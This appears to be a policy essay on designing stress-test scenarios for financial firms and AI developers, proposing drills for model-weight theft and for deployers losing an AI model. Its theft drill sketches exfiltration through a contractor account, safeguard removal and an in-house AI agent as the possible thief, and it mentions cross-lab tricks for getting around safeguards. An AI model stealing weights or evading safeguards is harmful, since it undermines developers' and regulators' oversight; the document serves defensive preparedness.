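Authorities usually choose a scenario for its severity, but they could choose it for what they would learn from the results. In *Designing Stress Scenarios* (2022), the economists Cecilia Parlatore and Thomas Philippon modelled a regulator that learns about a bank's hidden exposures by asking for its losses in hypothetical events, then decides what to make the bank do. The best scenarios in their model depend partly on what the regulator could do with the answers.

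A scenario's severity is a poor guide to how much it reveals about a bank's risks. In a harsh scenario, interest rates rise by 2 percentage points and property prices fall by 20 percent. Bank X loses 2 points of capital for each point that rates rise and 0.1 for each percent that property falls, for a total of 4 + 2 = 6 points. Bank Y loses 0.5 and 0.25 respectively, for a total of 1 + 5 = 6. The totals are identical, even though most of Bank X's loss comes from interest rates and most of Bank Y's from property. In a milder scenario where only interest rates rise, Bank X loses 4 points and Bank Y loses 1, so the supervisor can see that Bank X is the one to question about its bonds.

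The Federal Reserve's exploratory scenarios with rising interest rates worked somewhat like this. They could reveal dangerous holdings of long-term bonds that looked safe under its main scenario. A single recession scenario moves all the variables at once, and repeating it every year with small changes reveals little more.

The method can separate only those risks that the supervisor thought to vary. The example also assumes that doubling the shock doubles the loss, which fails badly in a bank run, where little happens until depositors panic. If the firm estimates its own losses, it can tailor the model to an informative scenario as easily as to a severe one.

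### Many variants of one event

A firm that survives one version of an event may fail in a slightly different one. Robust decision making, a planning method for when people cannot agree on the odds, addresses this by testing a plan in many possible futures to find the conditions in which it fails. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes it as testing strategies across hundreds of plausible futures to find which actions hold up in most of them.

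Suppose, in a simplified version of the broker outage at Lloyd's, that each broker normally sends an insurer 100 claims a day. The insurer's staff can handle 60 a day by hand, and the insurer can tolerate a backlog of 300. If one broker fails, the backlog grows by 40 claims a day and passes the limit on the eighth day. If two fail, it grows by 140 a day and passes the limit on the third day. If three fail, it passes the limit on the second day.

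A prescribed scenario in which one broker fails for five days would leave a backlog of 200, and the insurer would pass. But if the supervisor tried every outage from one to 14 days with one, two or three brokers down, the insurer would cope with only 10 of the 42 combinations. Its plan depends on no more than one broker failing, and for no longer than a week. The insurer could then decide whether to train more people to process claims by hand or to agree on another way for customers to reach it.

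The 10 out of 42 is not a probability, because nobody has said how likely each outage is. All 42 results also come from a single formula, so they would all be wrong if mistakes limited staff working by hand to 30 claims a day. Many variants can make an analysis look more thorough than it is when they all rest on the same assumption.

Testing variants of a scenario takes little effort on a computer but much more when people have to act them out. Lloyd's already asks syndicates to rerun their forecasts with heavier losses, and Kelly and colleagues at Google tested AI models on families of close variants in *Humanity's First Exam*. A supervisor can use computer runs to find the point where a plan fails, then hold one live exercise just beyond that point.

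### Testing general capabilities

In nearly every incident, staff have to notice that something is wrong, stop the damage, tell the people affected and restore the service. An authority can measure these abilities directly while changing the event each time. It might record how long staff take to call someone senior after the first sign of trouble, complete a shutdown after deciding on one, give customers correct instructions, and clear the backlog. It could then compare a firm's performance in a cyber attack with its performance in a flood.

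The Lloyd's exercise measured some of these abilities. Managing agents differed widely in how long they would let a broker stay silent before raising the alarm, from a few hours to two or three days. Several had no agreed way to check who had sent an urgent instruction once the normal systems were down, and few had secure alternatives for communicating. These gaps would also cause trouble in a fraud or a power cut. The dynamic test revealed a similar weakness that would matter in any crisis. KPMG found that the work fell heavily on a few specialists in reinsurance and in tracking what the firm had insured, who also had to keep ordinary business going.

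Scoring firms against a list of capabilities can narrow their preparation, as any score can, and this happened in the American nuclear exercises. An authority can avoid this by checking only some of the capabilities each time. It should also include events in which the right response is to do very little, since a firm that earns marks for a fast shutdown will learn to shut things down too readily. Even a capable crisis team can't make up for a firm's failure to buy reinsurance beforehand.

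Firms' responses also have to work together, as the ECB found with the 44 banks that all planned to sell assets. Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry to check this for AI. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios. AI developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans to find gaps and overlaps, such as two companies each waiting for the other to cut off access. Firms that failed to act as promised could lose a bond.

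The registry is only a proposal. Mengesha suggests that the scenario library could be open to many people while the plans stay restricted. This would bring back some of the original problem, because firms would know the scenarios and could write an excellent plan for each one and for nothing else. An independent panel with changing members would choose the scenarios, which should keep the library up to date. Drills with events from outside the library would show whether the plans were useful for other events.

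### The designs compared

No authority has run these designs side by side, so the ratings below are judgements based on the cases and calculations above. The first row describes a fixed scenario that the authority announces in advance.

| Design | Comparability | Resistance to gaming | Coverage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced fixed scenario | High | Low when the stakes are high | Only the named events | Low to moderate |
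| Reverse stress test | Low, though the authority can compare how severe each event had to be | Moderate, since a sluggish model makes a firm look safe | Wide across firms, but each firm may miss its own weak spot | Low if it replaces existing work |
| Live exercise with unseen injects | High if all firms get the same events | High for the events, lower for the date and format | Few events, but it also tests habits that carry over | High |
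| Exploratory scenario | Moderate | High, but firms may make little effort | Can include risks that are hard to measure | Low to moderate |
| Undisclosed pool | High if all firms get the same draw | High until the scenarios leak | Whatever the authors imagined | Moderate, with new scenarios to write every year |
| Scenarios chosen for what they reveal | High | Moderate, and lower if firms run their own models | Only the risks that the authority varies | Low to moderate |
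| Many variants | High if all firms use the same set | High if firms can't see the variants beforehand | Wide around known events, poor for new kinds | Low on a computer, very high with people |
| General capabilities | Moderate, because the measures stay the same while the events change | Moderate, since firms can drill for the checklist | Wide for the response, narrow for financial losses | Moderate to high |

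## Whether regulators should set fixed AI incident scenarios

The Bank of England will include a scenario about frontier AI (the most capable models) in its 2027 test of how financial firms cope with disruption. According to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), the test will examine how individual firms and the whole sector respond to AI-related incidents and restore their services. Banks will therefore face a prescribed AI scenario as deployers, but the main AI laws don't prescribe any scenarios for developers.

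### Proposals for AI drills

The UK Parliament's Treasury Committee had pressed for such tests. It urged regulators to drop their "wait and see" approach and prepare firms for market shocks set off by automated systems, Reuters reported in January in *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026). In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) rejected the "wait and see" description on the Bank's behalf but agreed that stress tests were valuable. An industry group that the Bank co-chairs had already published two scenarios in which attackers use new AI technology. In October the same group simulated disruption at a global cloud provider, and the authorities planned a December exercise to practise their own response to several simultaneous AI incidents.

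Most proposals for developers are voluntary or not yet implemented. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for exercises in which developers and deployers rehearse events such as model theft and settle who has the authority to decide. Zhang and colleagues want AI companies, computing providers and government agencies to hold regular tabletop exercises so that staff retain the lessons of earlier emergencies. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a voluntary pilot modelled on bank regulation. Its exercises would simulate an insider stealing from a lab, an attack on the training process and a sudden jump in ability at several labs at once.

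Other proposals would strengthen oversight without specifying incidents in advance. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that developers argue, before releasing a model, that it poses no unacceptable threat to national security. Any later event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have 24 hours to report it. A government agency could then investigate and require all relevant developers to fix the weakness. This definition can cover events that nobody listed, but the regime does not require anyone to rehearse a response.

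*A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that a regulator set safety standards and the government check that companies meet them. *The Frontier Scenario*, from the same group, illustrates the plan with an invented company that has 10 to 12 federal examiners in its offices all year. A separate government team tests each new model for 30 days, using tests the company has never seen. In the story, that team finds stronger hacking skills than the company had found, and the company has seven days to respond. Unseen tests would make it harder to train a model for the test, but they would not show whether staff could handle a theft.

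AI developers' proposals name categories of risk. Quartz (2026) reports that in June Anthropic asked Congress to require independent testing for four risks, including biological weapons and loss of control. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* gives a similar list.

Opponents in the United States mostly object to AI regulation in general, and drills have attracted little separate attention. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that the president opposed regulation. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes a more specific objection, that analysts generally cannot list the dangerous scenarios for AI agents in advance, and favours reverse stress tests.

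### The case for common scenarios

A company bears only part of the harm from an incident, so it has too little reason to prepare. Suppose a developer faces a 2 percent chance each year that someone will steal its best model. The theft would cost the developer $500 million and everyone else $5 billion. For $20 million a year, the developer could run a response programme that halves both losses. The programme would save the developer an average of only $5 million a year, so the developer would decline to run it, even though society as a whole would save $55 million.

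Mengesha adds that companies like to keep their options open. A written promise to cut off access in a certain situation limits what managers can do later, when a competitor may be catching up. Published plans contained little detail at the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's incident procedures a score of 50 percent because the company promised to develop procedures and run exercises but said little about what staff would do. Private preparation may have been better. A developer also has strong reasons to guard its weights, so it is more likely to neglect the steps that follow a theft, such as warning competitors that use the same supplier.

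Common scenarios would also make companies' results easier to compare. This matters less for developers than for banks. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts only about five frontier labs, so a regulator could get to know each one well. Comparison matters more for deployers, which number in the thousands.

Writing an event down in detail can expose missing steps even if nobody compares the results. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends testing policy proposals by writing a plausible story in which they work. When its writers drafted a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development, they noticed that the agreement needed verification technology that mostly didn't exist yet. A crisis plan can have a similar gap, such as an instruction to switch to a backup that nobody has bought.

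The argument that only an authority can see a shared failure is strongest for deployers. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 76 percent of surveyed financial firms used OpenAI's models and 57 percent used Google's. A firm can use a model without depending on it, but both the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) and the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warn about reliance on common providers.

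Suppose 100 banks rely on one model and each plans to switch to the same rival model if it fails. If the rival can serve only 30 more banks, 70 of the plans will fail, even though each would pass a drill that its bank ran alone. The developer of the failed model would know which customers had lost service, but not which models they all planned to switch to. An authority could find out by giving every bank the same outage scenario and adding up their planned responses, much as the ECB did when it found 44 banks planning to sell assets in a crisis.

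Mehta makes a similar argument about developers. If the same trick for getting around safeguards works on models from two labs, a central coordinator could notice before either lab did. He concedes that nobody yet collects the data this would require, and that banking regulators needed decades to build their equivalent.

### Objections and replies

AI changes faster than regulators can revise a list. Mehta notes that AI's abilities advance over weeks or months, while credit cycles take years. A regulator can partly reduce this problem by listing consequences instead of techniques. "A stranger has a copy of the model" will stay relevant long after a particular hacking method is obsolete. The list should also be in guidance that the regulator can change, because the published test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac was so hard to revise that it went badly out of date. Mehta suggests a review at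 least once a year and a faster route for emergencies, though quick revisions leave outsiders less time to find mistakes.

There are also very few past losses to learn from. Nobody knows whether to expect the theft of a leading model once in ten years or once in a hundred, or what it would cost. Mehta acknowledges a danger of importing "the appearance of rigour" from banking without the conditions that make banking's tools work. AI developers have no balance sheet of risks for an auditor to check, and no central bank can rescue everyone if a dangerous model spreads.

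This is a good reason not to attach capital requirements to AI scenarios yet. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes a stress test in which many AI models receive the same misleading signal, and firms whose models are too similar must hold extra capital. It presents this as conditional on the assumptions of its theoretical model. Running a rehearsal takes much less information than setting a capital requirement. For example, an authority can measure how long a lab takes to cut off an intruder without knowing how often intruders get in.

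A more serious objection is that a fixed scenario could narrow what companies prepare for. AI Futures Project considers anchoring on a single scenario perhaps the biggest risk of writing one, and banks have adjusted their balance sheets for stress tests. But a company that has barely started preparing has few other preparations for a fixed scenario to displace. The authority can also reduce the temptation to prepare only for the drill by penalising companies for failing to fix the problems it reveals, rather than for doing badly in it. The authority should never use a published scenario to judge how an AI model behaves, because the developer could train the model for it.

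Companies would lobby to put events they already handle on the list and keep awkward ones off. Mengesha expects this, and also expects officials to push for a wider list that extends their own powers. The independent panel he proposes would help, but it would need the people who best understand these systems, who work for the labs. These experts could advise on whether an event is technically possible while others decide whether to include it.

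Besides regulatory capture, Mehta worries that an authority with so much access to the labs could spy on them or punish those that fell out of political favour. He recommends legal limits on how the government uses the information, and an expiry date so that the system ends unless legislators renew it.

Some published details might help attackers. A report that a certain lab needs six hours to disable a contractor's account would be far more useful to a thief than the news that a regulator is worried about theft. The authority can publish the event and what companies must be able to do, while keeping the attack route and each company's weaknesses confidential. Outsiders would then have to trust the authority's account of the results, so it should at least publish totals and say how many companies fixed their problems on time.

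### A scenario for a developer

The theft of a model's weights is a suitable scenario for testing an AI developer because the damage continues after the company has fixed the security flaw. A developer can cut off customers who misuse its service, but it cannot switch off a stolen copy, and a thief may be able to remove the model's safeguards.

In this sketch the model takes up 2 terabytes and the company limits outgoing traffic from its storage to 100 megabits a second, so a full copy takes about 44 hours. The alert comes 12 hours after the copying begins, when the thief already has 27 percent of the model. Every further hour adds a little over 2 percent. The exercise lasts 72 hours, perhaps with simulated nights.

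| Time after the alert | What participants learn |
|---|---|
| Start, 02:10 on a Saturday | A contractor's account is sending large files out of the storage that holds an unreleased model |
| 3 hours | An engineer insists that it is a routine backup, and some logs are missing |
| 18 hours | Another lab finds the same contractor's account active on its systems |
| 30 hours | A seller online proves that they have the complete model, so there must have been a second route |
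| 50 hours | A journalist asks whether the public is in danger |

*The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026) offers a response sequence that the regulator could use as a standard. It was written for a model that behaves unexpectedly, but most of it also fits a theft. In the first six hours, the company preserves logs and other evidence before settling on an explanation. By the end of the first day, an independent evaluator has secure access to that evidence, because the company has strong reasons to prefer a reassuring story. On the second day, officials make decisions such as whether to warn other labs or foreign governments. On the third day, the public learns what happened and when to expect more news, but not the details that would help someone repeat it.

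The company would have to show that someone on duty at two in the morning can disable the account without waiting for an executive. It would need to identify which files were stolen and what someone could do with the model after removing its safeguards. It would also have to give computing providers enough information to look for the stolen copy, and write a first report that separates what staff have observed from what they suspect.

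Observers would record the time from the alert to a decision and from the decision to the cut-off, and how much of the model left in between. They would also check how soon the company warned the other lab and how many affected systems it missed. Mehta proposes similar measures, including how long an intruder remains inside and the quality of the company's disclosures.

Every lab would know that the exercise was about theft, but the organisers would vary the details. The thief might be an employee, a supplier or one of the company's own AI agents. The organisers could also change the day, make the head of security unreachable, or tell participants that the intruder can read the company's internal messages. In some runs, the file transfer should turn out to be a real backup, because shutting down half the company over a backup is also a mistake. Without such runs, participants would learn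 to assume the worst, as American nuclear plant staff did.

### A scenario for a hospital or bank

A deployer that relies on a model it doesn't control needs to practise working without it. This scenario starts with the model giving wrong answers, which are harder to notice than an outage.

| Time | Hospital | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 08:00 | A pharmacist finds a wrong dose in a discharge summary that the model drafted | A clerk finds that the model approved suspicious payments |
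| Monday, 12:00 | The developer says that an update on Sunday evening caused errors in some answers | The same |
| Monday, 15:00 | The developer withdraws the model and cannot say when it will return | The same |
| Tuesday | The backup model is overloaded because other hospitals have switched to it | The backup is overloaded because other banks have switched to it |
| Friday, 15:00 | The developer restores the model and says that it is safe | The same |

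The outage could also begin with a government order. In July 2026, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Homeland Security Department order developers to take emergency action against a dangerous model, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) points out that businesses using the model would then have to keep operating without it. An order that protects the public from one danger could therefore create another in hospitals that had not practised working without the model.

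A hospital would first have to list every process that uses the model, including those hidden inside software from other suppliers. It would also have to name the people who can order staff to stop using the model, and show how they would find patients whose records already contained errors. A bank would have to do the same for payments. Both would also need a way to test whether they can trust the restored model, since the developer had believed the faulty update was safe too.

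The hospital can estimate part of the damage beforehand. Suppose it produces 400 discharge summaries a day, and checking one that the model drafted takes 5 minutes, while writing one by hand takes 20. Without the model, staff could spend their usual checking time, about 33 hours a day, on writing summaries. With 60 extra staff hours a day, they could write 280. The backlog would grow by 120 a day and reach 480 after four days. The regulator might set a backlog limit of 200 and ask the hospital how it would stay below it, for example by postponing routine operations or using shorter forms.

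The main measurements would be the time from the first wrong answer to the decision to stop, the share of earlier errors that staff found, and the size of the backlog. Discussion alone can't provide all of these, so the hospital could switch the model off for an afternoon in one low-risk department and measure how much work gets done.

The regulator would vary the faulty task, the length of the outage and whether the backup worked. It might also have the developer's status page show that everything was normal. Every deployer would state which backup it would use and how much capacity it would need. The regulator could then add up the answers to check whether a backup would be overloaded, which a single hospital cannot tell on its own.

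### Four ways to set the scenarios

The table roughly compares the options using the six-hazard example and the same loss formula. In every row where the authority sets a test, the firm spends twelve units to get the best expected score it can.

| Option | How the firm spends its effort | Average loss over all six hazards |
|---|---|---|
| No prescribed scenarios, and the firm does little | Half a unit on each | 66.7 |
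| No prescribed scenarios, and the firm prepares fully | Two units on each | 33.3 |
| Fixed public list of three | Four on each named hazard, none on the others | 60.0 |
| Undisclosed set, with three drawn from all six | Two on each | 33.3 |
| Public core of two, with one unseen case drawn from the other four | 3.5 on each core hazard, 1.25 on each of the others | 37.0 |

In the mixed test, each of the four unnamed hazards has only a one-in-four chance of counting, yet the firm still puts 1.25 units of effort into each. The first units of effort on a neglected hazard reduce the loss so much that they are worthwhile even if the hazard is unlikely to be tested. Adding a single unseen case therefore removes most of the damage that a fixed list does in this example. This result depends on the score rising gradually with preparation. The authority can draw only hazards it has thought of, so each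 firm in the mixed test should also add a case of its own from a reverse stress test.

Setting no scenarios would be best if companies already prepare broadly, or if the authority knows too little to write a useful one. Early drills could show whether companies prepare broadly. If labs handled a surprise theft drill well without being required to rehearse for it, a compulsory list would add little except paperwork. Ortega's reporting regime could still catch incidents the labs had not expected.

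A fixed public list makes more sense if companies now do very little to prepare, if practising for the listed incidents also helps with others, and if the score has few consequences. It also suits small deployers. A clinic with one computer specialist can follow an instruction to practise working for two days without its AI model, but it may ignore a warning that anything could happen.

An undisclosed set gives the best result in the table if the authority can keep it secret and replace each case after using it. It would be most useful if companies were tailoring their preparations closely to published cases. However, the authority could not easily track progress on one event from year to year, and a company that failed could complain that nobody had told it what to prepare for.

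The mixed option looks best for now because nobody knows how broadly AI companies prepare, and this option would help find out. If companies improve in the public cases but not the unseen ones, the authority should shrink the public core. If they do equally well in both for several years, it can drop most of the unseen cases and save money. The comparison works only if the two kinds of case are about equally hard, so the authority should sometimes give a few companies a future core case before announcing it.

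Developers and deployers need different mixtures of public and unseen scenarios. There are only about five frontier labs, so an authority can run a live exercise for each one. Most of the exercise should be unseen, because these companies have the staff to tailor their preparation to a scenario they know in advance. The thousands of deployers should mostly test themselves against a public outage scenario, with surprise exercises for a sample of them and for the largest banks and hospitals. Requirements should also grow with a company's size, since Mehta warns that heavy compliance costs could leave only the biggest labs able to compete.

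### Who could run the tests

Britain could start with financial firms that deploy AI, because its regulators already run operational tests of banks. Those regulators have less power over AI developers. The Treasury can designate an AI provider as a critical third party, which would put its services to the financial sector under regulators' oversight, but Breeden confirmed in April 2026 that the Treasury had not yet designated anyone. Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026) records the committee's complaint about the delay. Health regulators oversee hospitals and understand the danger to patients, but they would need technical help to write a realistic scenario in which a model fails.

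In the European Union, the AI Office already receives developers' risk scenarios and could ask signatories of its code to add a common one, voluntarily at first. Staff may be the main constraint. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* puts the enforcement team at 36 people. Placing resident examiners at 12 companies, on the scale that Americans for Responsible Innovation imagines, would take 120 to 144 people. Drills would need far fewer, since a single team that spent six weeks preparing and running each one could cover five labs in 30 weeks.

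The United States has more of the labs but less legal power to test them. Mehta names the Commerce Department's export-control bureau and CAISI as possible coordinators, but acknowledges that neither can compel AI companies to report incidents. Lawfare doubts that the president could require vetting of models under existing national security laws, and compulsory drills would probably face the same problem. Even a new law would need staff to carry it out. The Institute for Security and Technology noted that, under one proposal for compulsory testing by CAISI before release, developers could release their models if CAISI missed its deadline.

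A modest drill requirement may have a better chance of becoming law than a licensing system. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state AI bills failed, while those that matched what companies already did became law. OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked Congress for binding rules, so they would have little reason to object in principle to an annual exercise. Until Congress acts, CAISI could offer the theft scenario to labs that volunteer. The labs least confident in their response would be the most likely to decline, so good results from the volunteers would be weak evidence about the rest.
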